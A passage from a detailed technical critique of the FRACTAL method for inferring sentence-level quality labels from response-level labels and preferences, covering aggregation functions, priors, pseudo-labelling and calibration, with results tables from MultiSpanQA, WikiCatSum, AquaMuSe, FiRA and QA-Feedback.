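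in which the three weights add up to 1. Makhija and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.1 and gave the bag loss most of the weight on all four datasets: 0.8 on MultiSpanQA, 0.7 on the two sets of summaries and 0.6 on FiRA. The pair prior got 0.2 on FiRA, 0.1 on the summaries and nothing on MultiSpanQA. They do not say which measure they used to choose the weights. If it was the sentence-level score, the choice itself required gold sentence labels.

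### The minimum or the product

The product of the M(x) is a natural alternative to the minimum. If M(x) is the probability that the source supports a sentence, and each sentence is supported or not independently of the others, the product is the probability that the source supports every sentence in the text. It also spreads the error signal over all of them.

Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, studied this choice in audio with the labels reversed. Their bags were recordings and their instances were short frames of sound. They compared the maximum with *noisy-or*, 1 − Π(1 − yᵢ), the probability that at least one frame is positive if the frames are independent. Swapping 0 and 1 turns noisy-or into the product.

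In one experiment, the system received the set of speech sounds in each utterance, but not their timing or order. With the maximum, the error rate on test recordings was 40.7%. With noisy-or it was 91.5%, and the system mostly predicted silence. A system that also received the order of the sounds had an error rate of 14.9%.

Noisy-or fails here because it multiplies probabilities across frames. One speech sound had a probability of only about 0.02 in each of 130 frames, but noisy-or combined these into a probability of 0.93 that the sound occurred somewhere. That prediction was nearly right for the recording, so raising any frame's probability would have reduced the training loss very little. Noisy-or also exaggerates false alarms, because neighbouring frames tend to be wrong together and it counts one mistake many times.

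Summaries are much shorter, at about five sentences, so the effect should be milder, but it doesn't disappear. If an unsupported summary has five sentences and each scores 0.87, the product is down to 0.5, although no sentence has a low score. The bag loss is then 0.69. With the minimum instead of the product, the loss would be 2.04, giving a much stronger training signal to score at least one sentence as unsupported.

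Makhija and colleagues compared the product and the minimum on WikiCatSum. With the bag loss alone, the AUC-ROC was 0.449 for the product and 0.478 for the minimum. Both are below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so these scores are weak evidence about which is better. With both priors added, the product reached 0.599 and the minimum 0.643. A generalised mean, a smooth function that can come close to the minimum, reached 0.631. The order agrees with the audio results, but Makhija and colleagues don't report variation between runs for this comparison, and other results on the dataset vary by 0.02 to 0.07 from run to run.

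Wang and colleagues' audio systems used recurrent networks, which pass information between neighbouring frames, so an error signal at one frame also reaches the frames around it. FRACTAL lacks this advantage because it scores each sentence separately, and correcting one sentence's score affects another's only through the shared parameters.

### Results on the four datasets

Makhija and colleagues compared FRACTAL with five other ways of scoring sentences. The similarity score uses the point prior alone, without training. The entailment scorer is an existing language model with 11 billion parameters that predicts whether one text follows from another. The response-level model learns to label whole passages or summaries and then scores single sentences. The bag loss model learns without priors. The supervised model learns from gold sentence labels, and its results show roughly how well this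 architecture can do. FRACTAL's results include a final stage that retrains the model on pseudo-labels that agree with each text's known label.

| Method | MultiSpanQA (AUC-ROC) | WikiCatSum (AUC-ROC) | AquaMuSe (AUC-ROC) | FiRA (average error in grades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 0.455 | 0.408 | 0.632 | not reported |
| Entailment scorer | 0.631 | 0.639 | 0.793 | not reported |
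| Response-level model | 0.582 | not reported | 0.695 | 0.319 |
| Bag loss | 0.662 | 0.478 | 0.747 | 0.304 |
| FRACTAL | 0.687 | 0.643 | 0.815 | 0.293 |
| Supervised model | 0.734 | 0.831 | 0.878 | 0.283 |

For FiRA, the last column is an error measure, so lower is better. FRACTAL ranks second to the supervised model on every dataset, but some of its leads over the other methods are too small to mean much.

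The result is clearest on AquaMuSe, where FRACTAL beats the bag loss by 0.068 and the entailment scorer by 0.022, and the trained models' scores vary by less than 0.01 between runs. FRACTAL used a far smaller model than the entailment scorer and only 3,000 labelled summaries. On MultiSpanQA, FRACTAL leads the bag loss by 0.025, but the scores of both methods vary by more than 0.06 between runs, so ten runs of each are too few to establish that lead. On WikiCatSum, FRACTAL effectively ties with the entailment scorer, leading by 0.004, and trails the supervised model by nearly 0.19.

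On FiRA, the methods span only 0.036 of a grade, on a scale from 0 to 4, from the response-level model to the supervised one. FRACTAL closes about half of the gap between the bag loss and the supervised model. It is hard to judge how useful any of the models is, because the paper does not give the error of a model that assigns the same grade to every sentence.

Accuracy gives a different impression of the MultiSpanQA results because a method can score well without finding any answer sentences. The similarity score finds none and is 85.1% accurate, slightly above the bag loss model at 84.9% and FRACTAL at 84.3%. According to the appendix, FRACTAL found about 23% of the answer sentences and the entailment scorer found 18%. The supervised model, which has the same architecture as FRACTAL but was trained on gold labels, found only 44%.

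The comparison between the bag loss model and the response-level model is the best evidence that the aggregation function itself helps. Both use the same labels and no priors, but the bag loss model has to predict a text's label by combining scores for single sentences. Its AUC-ROC was 0.08 higher on MultiSpanQA, again with wide variation between runs, and 0.05 higher on AquaMuSe. Makhija and colleagues suggest that a model trained on long texts does not generalise well to single sentences.

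The advantage does not appear in predictions for whole texts. On whole MultiSpanQA passages, the response-level model had an AUC-ROC of 0.681, the bag loss model 0.678 and the supervised sentence model 0.653, the reverse of their order on sentences. On FiRA, too, the supervised model had the largest average error for whole paragraphs. These differences are within the variation between runs, but there is no evidence here that the model with the best sentence scores also predicts response-level labels best.

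Wang and colleagues found the same thing with sounds such as train horns. The maximum and noisy-or were about equally good at detecting which sounds a recording contained, with F1 scores of 50.1 and 49.6. The maximum was better at locating the sounds, at 45.8 against 40.9, even though the researchers had set the cut-offs for both methods on the test data. A developer who has only response-level labels could therefore choose the wrong method without noticing.

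### How much the priors contribute

Makhija and colleagues report the effect of the priors alone on AquaMuSe only in the 2024 version. Adding the similarity and pair priors raised the AUC-ROC from 0.747 to 0.789, and training on pseudo-labels then raised it to 0.814. The priors thus account for somewhat more than half of the gain, but without the pseudo-labels the method would not have beaten the entailment scorer, which scored 0.793. On FiRA, nearly all of the improvement came from the priors, which reduced the error from 0.304 to 0.294.

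The priors gave almost no benefit on MultiSpanQA. The point prior raised the AUC-ROC from 0.662 to 0.668, and the pair prior alone lowered it to 0.629. Both changes are within the variation between runs.

WikiCatSum has by far the largest gain, which is strange because the similarity score and the bag loss each rank sentences worse than guessing, at 0.408 and 0.478. Makhija and colleagues combined the two and got 0.636. Adding only the pair prior to the bag loss raised its score to just 0.518.

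They suggest that priors supply information about single sentences that the response-level labels lack. That fits AquaMuSe, where the similarity score is better than chance. It cannot easily explain WikiCatSum, where an unsupported sentence is more likely than not to have a higher similarity score than a supported one, so that on average the prior points the wrong way. (PaLM 2's replacement sentences might be more generic than the originals, and so closer to the document as a whole, but nobody has checked.)

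The prior more likely helps by stabilizing training. Under the hard minimum, only one sentence per summary receives an error signal, and early in training the choice of that sentence is nearly arbitrary. The prior gives every sentence a moderate target, which keeps the scores from becoming extreme before the model has learned anything from the labels. Shuffling the similarity scores among the sentences would be an easy way to test this explanation. If the shuffled prior helped as much as the real one, the prior's content would be irrelevant. The paper does not include this test.

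A further experiment in the appendix supports the second explanation. Makhija and colleagues varied the share of supported summaries in the WikiCatSum training set, which was 50% in the main results.

| Supported summaries in training | Bag loss | Bag loss with priors | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.735 |
| 40% | 0.569 | 0.618 | 0.759 |
| 50% | 0.478 | 0.639 | 0.831 |
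| 60% | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.784 |
| 70% | 0.563 | 0.626 | 0.721 |

With the bag loss alone, the score varies with no pattern across the five shares. It is lowest, at 0.478, for the 50% mix used in the main results, where it also varied much more between runs than at any other share. With priors, the score stays between 0.618 and 0.639. The priors add 0.161 at 50% but only 0.012 to 0.063 at the other shares, and these smaller gains are probably a better guide to how much the priors help on this dataset.

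### Borrowed labels

Makhija and colleagues also tried the entailment scorer as a prior on WikiCatSum, weighting it 0.4 against 0.6 for the bag loss. This scored 0.643, compared with 0.639 for the scorer alone, so adding 45,000 labelled summaries helped very little.

This prior also brings in gold labels of another kind. The scorer comes from *TRUE* (2022), which compares methods for checking whether a text is consistent with its source. Makhija and colleagues say only that the scorer was trained on several datasets for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Such datasets usually consist of pairs of texts that people have labelled. For FEVER, one of the datasets described in *TRUE*, annotators wrote claims and marked whether Wikipedia supported or refuted them. This is almost the same judgement as a gold sentence label for a summary, which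 FRACTAL is supposed to do without.

So a score that relies on the entailment prior does not come from response-level labels alone. It is unclear whether this applies to FRACTAL's final figure for WikiCatSum. The pseudo-labels were supposed to come from the best model with priors. The model with the entailment prior was best by a small margin, but the appendix lists the similarity and pair priors as the best setting. The discrepancy matters little, because the model with those two priors reached 0.639 without using the scorer.

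Borrowed labels may not be a drawback for a developer who only wants to find unsupported sentences, because the scorer already exists and needs no labelled summaries from the developer. Building a good scorer may not even require human labels. On the benchmark from *TRUE*, the best earlier entailment model was a large T5 model trained on the labelled dataset ANLI. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) used the same benchmark and found that a T5 model of that size did about 2% better on average when trained on synthetic examples than when trained on WANLI, the best of the three existing datasets it compared. Response-level labels are more valuable where no such scorer exists, for instance when the label reflects a judgement of tone or usefulness.

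### Can a bad prior do harm?

In an appendix, Makhija and colleagues address the concern that priors may be unreliable. They describe priors as coarse hints, not the model's final predictions, and say developers should adapt them to the task. Each prior has its own weight in the loss, so the search over weights can reduce or remove one that doesn't help. They argue that similarity to the question is a useful signal of relevance in MultiSpanQA, but that a task about factual accuracy would need a different signal.

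Their own results contradict the example. On MultiSpanQA the similarity score has an AUC-ROC of 0.455, so answer sentences tend to be slightly less similar to the question than other sentences. The passage about hangings suggests why, since its sentences about the gallows are closely related to the subject of the question, whereas the sentence with the answer consists mostly of names, dates and prisons. The similarity prior did not visibly worsen the results on MultiSpanQA, perhaps because its weight was only 0.2.

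The safeguard also depends on how developers choose the weights. With gold sentence labels for a validation set, they would notice a harmful prior at once. Without those labels, they can only check whether a prior improves predictions for whole texts, and on MultiSpanQA and FiRA the models that predicted whole texts best did not have the best sentence scores.

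## Turning model scores into sentence labels that agree with the response label

A model trained with FRACTAL's bag loss and priors gives every sentence a probability, but these probabilities can still contradict the response label. For example, the model might score every sentence of a failed summary above 0.5. Makhija and colleagues therefore add a final step, PsLab, which turns the probabilities into definite labels that agree with the known label of each response. They then retrain the model on these pseudo-labels as if annotators had supplied them. PsLab needs a label for each response, so it cannot use preferences, which only compare two responses.

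### Finding the most likely labels that fit

If the sentences are independent, the likelihood of a set of labels is the product of the model's probabilities for the individual labels. PsLab chooses the most likely set that agrees with the response label. The steps below use 1 for a sound sentence, 0 for a faulty one, and the minimum as the aggregation function.

1. If the response passed, label every sentence 1.
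2. If it failed, give each sentence whichever label the model considers more likely.
3. If step 2 has labelled every sentence 1, change the sentence with the lowest probability of being sound to 0.

This procedure finds the most likely labels that agree with the response label. A passed response allows only one labelling. For a failed response, step 2 makes every factor in the product as large as possible, so if the result contains a 0, no other labelling is more likely. If it contains no 0, at least one label has to change. Changing a sentence with probability p from 1 to 0 multiplies the likelihood by (1 − p)/p. This ratio is at most 1 for every sentence here, so changing more than one label cannot increase the likelihood. The best label to change is that of the sentence with the lowest p, where the ratio is largest.

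The response label therefore doesn't affect the pseudo-labels for a failed response in which the model already predicts a fault. Those pseudo-labels are the model's predictions rounded to 0 or 1.

The graded version is for FiRA, where a paragraph's grade is the highest of its sentence grades. PsLab first gives each sentence its most probable grade. If all of these are below the paragraph's grade, PsLab raises one sentence to that grade, choosing the one that reduces the likelihood least. Suppose the paragraph has grade 2. One sentence has a probability of 0.6 for grade 1 and 0.3 for grade 2, and another has 0.5 for grade 0 and 0.2 for grade 2. Raising the first sentence multiplies the likelihood by 0.5 and raising the second multiplies it by 0.4, so PsLab raises the first. If some sentences are above the paragraph's grade, PsLab lowers each of them to its most probable permitted grade, then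 raises one sentence if none is at the paragraph's grade. The proof is similar to the one for the binary case. At least one sentence must have the paragraph's grade and all the others can keep their most probable permitted grades, so the only choice is which sentence to raise.

### What the definite labels discard

Consider a failed response with three sentences, which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of being sound.

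| Faulty sentences | Likelihood | Chance, given that the response is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.432 | 0 |
| Only the third | 0.288 | 0.51 |
| Only the second | 0.108 | 0.19 |
| Only the first | 0.048 | 0.08 |
| Two or all three | 0.124 | 0.22 |

The response label rules out the first row, although it has the highest likelihood. PsLab then chooses the second row and labels the third sentence faulty and the others sound. Even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, there is only a 51% chance that all three labels are correct.

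We can also work out the chance that each sentence is faulty. The response has at least one fault with probability 1 − 0.432 = 0.568, and any faulty sentence makes the response faulty, so the chance for sentence i is

(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p₁p₂p₃).

| Sentence | Chance of a fault before seeing the response label | Chance after seeing it | Chance implied by PsLab's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |
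| Second | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 |

Learning that the response failed should raise the estimated probability of a fault in every sentence. PsLab raises it only for the third sentence and labels the other two as certainly sound. The second sentence's probability should rise to 0.35, but its training label lowers it to 0.

Longer responses make this worse. If a failed response has ten sentences that all score about 0.9, PsLab labels the lowest-scoring one faulty, even though it has only about a 15% chance of being faulty.

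An alternative is to train on the values in the third column, since cross-entropy accepts fractions as targets. Makhija and colleagues do not test this, and it might not work better. The fractions are only as accurate as the model's probabilities and the independence assumption, whereas step 3 of PsLab requires only that the right sentence have the lowest score.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which applies MIL to the truth of statements, uses a different rule: it pools the instances from all positive bags and labels a fixed share of them positive, starting with the highest scores. (It also excludes instances from parts of a statement where no signal is expected.) Applied to faults, this rule could mark several sentences in one failed response and none in another, so the sentence labels might not agree with the response label. A developer would also need to know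 roughly what share of the sentences in failed responses are faulty.

### Label calibration and probability calibration

Makhija and colleagues call their pseudo-labels calibrated, meaning that the sentence labels reproduce the response label (label calibration). In statistics, a model is usually called calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that, for example, about 70% of the sentences it scores at 70% are sound.

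Sentence labels can agree with the response label and still be wrong. Suppose every response were like the three-sentence example and retraining reproduced the pseudo-labels exactly. The sentence labels would always agree with the response labels, but the model would be completely certain about every sentence and right about only 73% of them. Real retraining is less extreme, because a model that sees similar sentences with different labels learns a score between those labels.

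*Calibratable Disambiguation Loss for Multi-Instance Partial-Label Learning* (2025) proves a similar point for a related problem in which each bag has several candidate labels. The model's calibration error is at most the sum of two gaps: the gap between the model's confidence and the pseudo-label weights, and the gap between those weights and the true probabilities. Retraining the model to fit the pseudo-labels more closely can shrink the first gap but not the second.

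Makhija and colleagues report no measure of probability calibration. Their main measure, AUC-ROC, cannot detect miscalibration because it depends only on how the model ranks the sentences. For example, halving every probability would not change the AUC-ROC.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the two usual measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions with similar probabilities, takes the gap in each group between the average prediction and the actual share of positives, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Lower is better for both, but a model can have a low ECE even if it does not distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. For example, if 85% of steps are correct, a model that outputs 0.85 for every step has an ECE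 of 0 and a Brier score of 0.13.

The most relevant measurements are for steps in mathematical solutions. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) asked several models whether each of the 16,548 steps in ProcessBench was correct and compared the answers with human labels. The general judge in the table below is a 27-billion-parameter language model whose probabilities come from its next-token predictions. The decision model, a product of the researchers' employer, is built on the same language model but has a part trained to output probabilities. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is a process reward model, trained specifically to score steps.

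| Model | AUC-ROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General judge, unadjusted | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
| General judge, adjusted | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Decision model, unadjusted | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| Decision model, adjusted | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, adjusted | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |

The adjustment corrects the probabilities and is fitted on 100 labelled solutions. It cut the general judge's ECE from 0.211 to 0.015 without changing its AUC-ROC, so the judge's original probabilities were very poor even though its ranking was good. The correction needs only a small labelled set, but solutions in ProcessBench average about five steps, so 100 of them contain roughly 500 gold labels.

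Such a correction may also stop working when the problems change. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted one for judging whole solutions on problems of mixed difficulty and then used it on hard ones. The decision model's predicted chance that a solution was correct averaged 28%, but only 17% of the solutions were correct.

Park and colleagues found much larger errors for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but they compared its scores with something different, the chance that a given language model would reach the correct final answer from that step. Across six language models, the ECE ranged from 0.098 to 0.279 on the problem set MATH500 and from 0.236 to 0.508 on harder competition problems. The scores were mostly too high. After the researchers retrained the model's output layer on success rates from sampled continuations, the ranges fell to 0.086–0.152 and 0.004–0.098. The lowest error, 0.004, was easy to achieve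 because it belongs to a small model that solves only 0.4% of the competition problems, so predicting almost certain failure every time would be nearly perfect.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, trace errors of this kind to two sources. The first is limited training data and imperfect training. The second is that the training labels often record how frequently a strong model succeeds from a given step, while the model now writing the solution is weaker. Their own process reward model overestimated a weaker model's success rates even on familiar kinds of problem. The first source could affect any inferred score. The second should not affect scores for whether a sentence is true, because a sentence's truth doesn't depend on which model writes the next sentence.

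Probability calibration matters for PsLab too, because step 2 uses a cut-off of 0.5. If a model's probabilities are all too high, PsLab will tend to mark exactly one sentence as faulty in each failed response, however many faults the response has. If they are all too low, it will mark many sound sentences as faulty.

### How much PsLab helps

Makhija and colleagues claim that PsLab improves on the model with priors for all tasks. The table shows the AUC-ROC on three of their datasets, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

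| Dataset | Best model with priors | After PsLab |
|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA | 0.668 ± 0.054 | 0.687 ± 0.062 |
| PRM800K | 0.588 ± 0.017 | 0.593 ± 0.014 |
| WikiCatSum | 0.643 ± 0.024 | 0.643 ± 0.031 |

The first figure for MultiSpanQA comes from a model with only the similarity prior, and the first figure for WikiCatSum comes from a model with the entailment prior. The gains on MultiSpanQA and PRM800K are well within one standard deviation, and there is no gain on WikiCatSum. Averages over ten runs vary less than single runs, but both gains are still smaller than the standard errors of the differences, about 0.026 for MultiSpanQA and 0.007 for PRM800K. Accuracy on PRM800K fell slightly, from 0.622 to 0.618.

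The results on the other two datasets are better. On FiRA, the average error barely changed, but the average squared error fell from 0.155 to 0.152, a small drop that is probably not due to chance. On AquaMuSe, the gain of 0.025 in AUC-ROC in the 2024 version of the paper was much larger than the variation between runs. The claim therefore holds clearly for AquaMuSe, weakly for FiRA and not for the remaining three datasets.

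Of the four datasets with an AUC-ROC, AquaMuSe was also the one where the model with priors initially performed best. This makes sense because a better model produces more accurate pseudo-labels, but four datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

It is also unclear whether PsLab's improvement on AquaMuSe comes from making the sentence labels agree with the response labels or simply from a second round of training. Makhija and colleagues do not compare PsLab with retraining on the model's rounded predictions while ignoring the response labels.

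### Labels that match an average

When the response label is an average of the sentence labels, it fixes the number of good sentences, and the pseudo-labels must match that number. In the three-sentence example, an average of 2/3 means that exactly one sentence is faulty, again most likely the third. An average of 1/3 means that only one is good, most likely the first. With two classes, we can always find the most likely labels by sorting the sentences by their probability of being good and labelling the required number from the top as good.

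With more classes, sorting isn't enough, because assigning one instance to its most probable class may use up a place that would be better given to another instance. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints*, solve this with *minimum-cost maximum-flow*, a method from logistics. Their method, LLP-DC, builds a network in which one unit flows from a source through each instance to one of the classes, and then to an end point. The link from an instance to a class has weight −log p, where p is the model's probability for that class, and the known proportions limit how many units can pass through each class. The flow that carries all the units with the smallest total weight gives the most likely labels with the right counts, because minimising a sum of −log p is the same as maximising the product of the probabilities. For m instances and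 q classes, the computation grows as m²q², far more slowly than the number of possible assignments.

LLP-DC is called "dual" because it applies the proportions twice. Its loss combines ordinary proportion matching with a second term, given half the weight, that trains the model on the pseudo-labels. The method was designed for images. It takes the pseudo-labels from a lightly altered copy of each image and trains on a heavily altered one, using a pseudo-label only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.6.

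With that threshold, LLP-DC never trains on a pseudo-label that contradicts the model's prediction, because a class with a probability of 0.6 or more is always the model's most likely class. In the three-sentence example with an average of 2/3, the third sentence gets the label "faulty", but the model gives this label a probability of only 0.4. LLP-DC would therefore leave that sentence out and train on the two that the model already classified as sound. At this setting, the flow calculation can remove labels that conflict with the proportions, but any correction to the model's predictions has to come from the loss on averages.

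LLP-DC still gave good results on the image collection CIFAR-10. With bags of 16, it classified 95.97% of images correctly, compared with 91.59% for proportion matching and 96.05% for training on individual labels. With bags of 128, proportion matching fell to 64.95%, while LLP-DC reached 94.47%. LLP-DC did not always beat earlier methods, although the paper says it consistently improves on them. On MiniImageNet, which has 100 classes and fewer images, the earlier method L²P-AHIL did better with bags of 16, at 70.26% against 66.90%, and slightly better with bags of 32. LLP-DC was ahead with bags of 64 and 128, but its accuracy was only 38.64% and 19.01%.

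None of these tests used text, and all of them used random bags, but a response is not a random set of sentences. Altering a sentence without changing whether it is true is also harder than cropping or flipping a picture.

### How retraining locks in mistakes

Pseudo-labels can turn a model's early mistake into training data. In the example about the atmosphere, a half-trained model gave the true sentence about oxygen a probability of 0.3 and the false one about carbon dioxide 0.8. Because the response failed, PsLab would label the oxygen sentence faulty and the carbon dioxide sentence sound. The bag loss with the minimum at least gave no training signal for the carbon dioxide sentence, whereas retraining on the pseudo-labels would teach the model to score that false sentence as correct.

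Passed responses partly limit the damage. If they contain similar sentences about oxygen, PsLab labels those sentences sound, and training on the conflicting labels counteracts the model's error. The false sentence about carbon dioxide gets no such correction, because it should appear only in failed responses, where PsLab has already labeled another sentence unsound.

If a judge passes a response that contains an error, PsLab labels every sentence as sound, including the one with the error, whatever the model predicts. This could happen in the summary datasets, whose reference summaries may contain unfiltered errors.

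If a judge fails a sound response, PsLab must label at least one sentence faulty even though none is. Suppose the model gives three sentences probabilities of being sound of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, which makes the chance of any fault about 6%, and that judges fail one in ten sound responses and never pass a faulty one. If the model's probabilities are right, a failed response is sound about 61% of the time, and the third sentence has only a 20% chance of being faulty. PsLab still labels that sentence faulty because it treats the response label as certain. Retraining then gives this pseudo-label as much weight as any other.

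An experiment in Ma and colleagues' paper on dual constraints may show that self-training can fail badly. One method they tested combines proportion matching with pseudo-labels from SoftMatch, an established method for learning from partly labelled data. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, this combination reached 80.14% accuracy with bags of 16 but only 2.40% with bags of 32. With bags of 32, proportion matching alone reached 69.92% and LLP-DC reached 79.85%. We would expect such a drop from a model that keeps training on its own mistakes, but unsuitable settings could also have caused it, and the paper does not investigate the cause.

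LLP-DC partly protects against this by recomputing the pseudo-labels throughout training, so a label can change as the model improves, and by keeping the loss on averages as a check. According to the paper, giving the pseudo-labels too much weight may still amplify their errors and make training unstable. PsLab computes its labels once, from a finished model, and retrains without the bag loss or a confidence threshold. Adding a threshold above 0.5 would remove every label that step 3 had changed to agree with the response label, because the model gives each of those labels a lower probability than the one it replaced.

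## Sentence scores from preference comparisons

Star ratings, grades and pass-or-fail labels each describe one response. RLHF data usually gives less information, because an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer learns that response A beat response B, but not whether either was good.

### From sentence scores to a preference

Most reward models connect scores with comparisons through the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength s, and the chance that A beats B is

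s_A / (s_A + s_B).

A competitor with a strength of 3 therefore beats one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. Reward models normally set s = exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. The chance that A wins then depends only on the difference between the two scores:

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. Wu and colleagues used this logistic form to train an ordinary preference reward model, which gives each response a single score.

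To infer sentence scores, a developer pools each response's sentence scores into a response score, then applies the formula to the response scores. In FRACTAL, Makhija and colleagues predict the probability that each sentence is good, average these probabilities over the response, and use the averages directly as the strengths. The table compares this ratio form with the logistic form applied to the same averages.

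| Sentence scores in A | Sentence scores in B | Chance that A wins (ratio form) | Chance that A wins (logistic form) | Sentences above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 3 |
| 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 2 |

### What comparisons leave open

The second row of the table halves every score in the first. The ratio form gives the same prediction, even though the number of sentences scoring above 0.5 falls from three to none. The third row subtracts 0.2 from every score, and here the logistic form gives the same prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the scale of the scores under the ratio form or their zero point under the logistic form. Under either form, they cannot determine the score below which a sentence counts as bad, however many comparisons are collected.

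Summing the sentence scores instead of averaging them would not solve this. Adding a constant to every sentence's score would then change the logistic prediction whenever one response had more sentences than the other, but the fitted constant would depend on how much annotators like long responses.

The missing zero point matters if the scores are used as rewards. Adding a positive constant to each sentence's reward encourages a language model to write more sentences, and adding a negative constant encourages it to stop early.

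The scale can also differ between questions. Both responses in a comparison answer the same question, and FRACTAL's model sees the question along with each sentence. It could therefore halve its scores for one question but not another without changing any prediction. A single network probably keeps the scale roughly similar across questions, but the preference loss doesn't require it. AUC-ROC over a whole test set compares sentences from different questions, so a model could rank the sentences perfectly within each answer and still score below 1.

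FRACTAL's similarity prior does fix the scale, but the cut-off then comes from the prior and not from the annotators.

PsLab has no response label to match, but a preference still rules out some labellings. Suppose responses A and B have three sentences each, all 64 ways of labelling the sentences good or bad are equally likely beforehand, and A is preferred because a larger share of its sentences is good. Only 22 labellings remain, and a sentence in A has a 73% chance of being good, compared with 27% for a sentence in B. The preference is more informative than a failing label on a three-sentence response under the minimum rule, which raises the chance that a given sentence is bad only from 50% to 57%.

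A version of PsLab for preferences therefore seems possible. For each pair of good-sentence counts that would make A the winner, it could label that many of the highest-scoring sentences in each response as good, then keep the most likely set of labels. It would change nothing when the model's rounded predictions already put A ahead, and it would assume that every preference is correct.

Another weakness of averaging is that each comparison pushes all the winning response's sentence scores up equally and all the losing response's down equally. Only variation between responses can therefore separate good sentences from bad ones, as with labels that are averages.

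With the ratio form, training can also reduce the loss by lowering the score of a good sentence that had no effect on the choice. Suppose both responses contain the same good sentence, which the model scores 0.8. Each has one other sentence, scored 0.8 in the winner and 0.2 in the loser. The averages are 0.8 and 0.5, so the predicted chance that the winner wins is 0.62. If the model lowers the shared sentence to 0.2, the averages become 0.5 and 0.2, and the chance rises to 0.71. In the logistic form, the shared sentence's score cancels out when the responses have the same number of sentences.

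### The QA-Feedback dataset

Testing sentence scores inferred from preferences requires both preferences and gold sentence labels for the same kind of text. Wu and colleagues collected both in QA-Feedback, which they built from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. One question is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, which is ambiguous because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that year. Wu and colleagues trained the language model T5-large on 1,000 reference answers, then had it answer another 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question.

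Fifteen annotators, chosen through a qualification test, marked errors in one response per question. They marked spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and spans with facts that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also noted whether the response left out information. When two people annotated the same response, they rarely chose exactly the same span boundaries, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent in 83% of cases, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%. (A comma or semicolon ends a sub-sentence.)

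The preferences came from the same annotators, who took into account every error they could find. Without ties, there were 14,981 training pairs.

Makhija and colleagues trained on the preferences and tested only on the labels for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. The preferences are therefore not an aggregate of the labels that the model has to recover. Annotators might have preferred a response because its facts were right or because it left out less. Three quarters of the marked responses were incomplete, and no sentence score can represent missing information. Copying another sentence from the passages can also make a response more complete while adding words that an annotator would call irrelevant.

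The preferences were also hard to predict. Wu and colleagues' preference reward model correctly predicted which response annotators preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They say this is because overall comparisons are more ambiguous and subjective than judgements about one kind of error.

### FRACTAL on QA-Feedback

FRACTAL's AUC-ROC on sentences was 0.537, compared with 0.511 for the bag loss without priors and 0.652 for a model trained on gold labels. The similarity score, which uses no preferences and no training, reached 0.535. FRACTAL's lead of 0.002 over the similarity score is smaller than FRACTAL's standard deviation between runs (0.003), so Makhija and colleagues' results do not show that the preferences helped to rank the sentences.

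The loss weights suggest the same thing. The best setting gave the preference loss a weight of only 0.3, the similarity prior 0.2 and the pair prior 0.5. On the other datasets, the term corresponding to the preference loss had most of the weight. Combining the preference loss with only the similarity prior gave 0.517, which is worse than using the similarity score without the preferences.

Makhija and colleagues summarise FRACTAL's result as about 80% of the supervised model's performance, but guessing would reach 77%. FRACTAL achieved about a quarter of the supervised model's improvement over guessing. Its accuracy was 51.9%. In Wu and colleagues' training labels, 52% of sub-sentences have no error of this kind, so if the test set is similar, labelling every sub-sentence as good would be just as accurate.

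The FRACTAL paper's printed example shows the kind of mistake that averaging can cause. The question is what the pirate in SpongeBob is called. The preferred response names two pirates, Patchy from the television series and Burger Beard from the film. The other response describes the film and says that it follows a pirate named Burger Beard. FRACTAL marked the sentence naming him as bad, although the preferred response correctly gave the same name. The preferred response has three sentences but only two listed labels, both good.

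Part of the difficulty lies in the task, which is hard even for models trained on gold labels. The supervised model was only 69.1% accurate, and Wu and colleagues' relevance model, which had a different architecture, was 69.6% accurate on sub-sentences. They examined 20 of its mistakes, and all involved background information, which annotators sometimes accept as useful and sometimes mark as irrelevant. A preference between two whole answers gives very little information about which background annotators will accept.

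The supervised figure needs some caution because Makhija and colleagues count about 93,800 training sentences, while Wu and colleagues report only 15,438 sub-sentences with training labels of this kind. Counting a response once for every pair it appears in could explain part of the difference. It would not explain where the extra gold labels came from, because annotators marked errors in only one response per question.

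This is also the only dataset on which FRACTAL uses averaging, and the averages always come from the model's own predictions. Makhija and colleagues present their method as covering LLP, and their introduction says averaging applies to retrieval, but they use the maximum on both retrieval datasets. They never test the standard LLP case, in which the developer knows what share of the sentences in each response are good.

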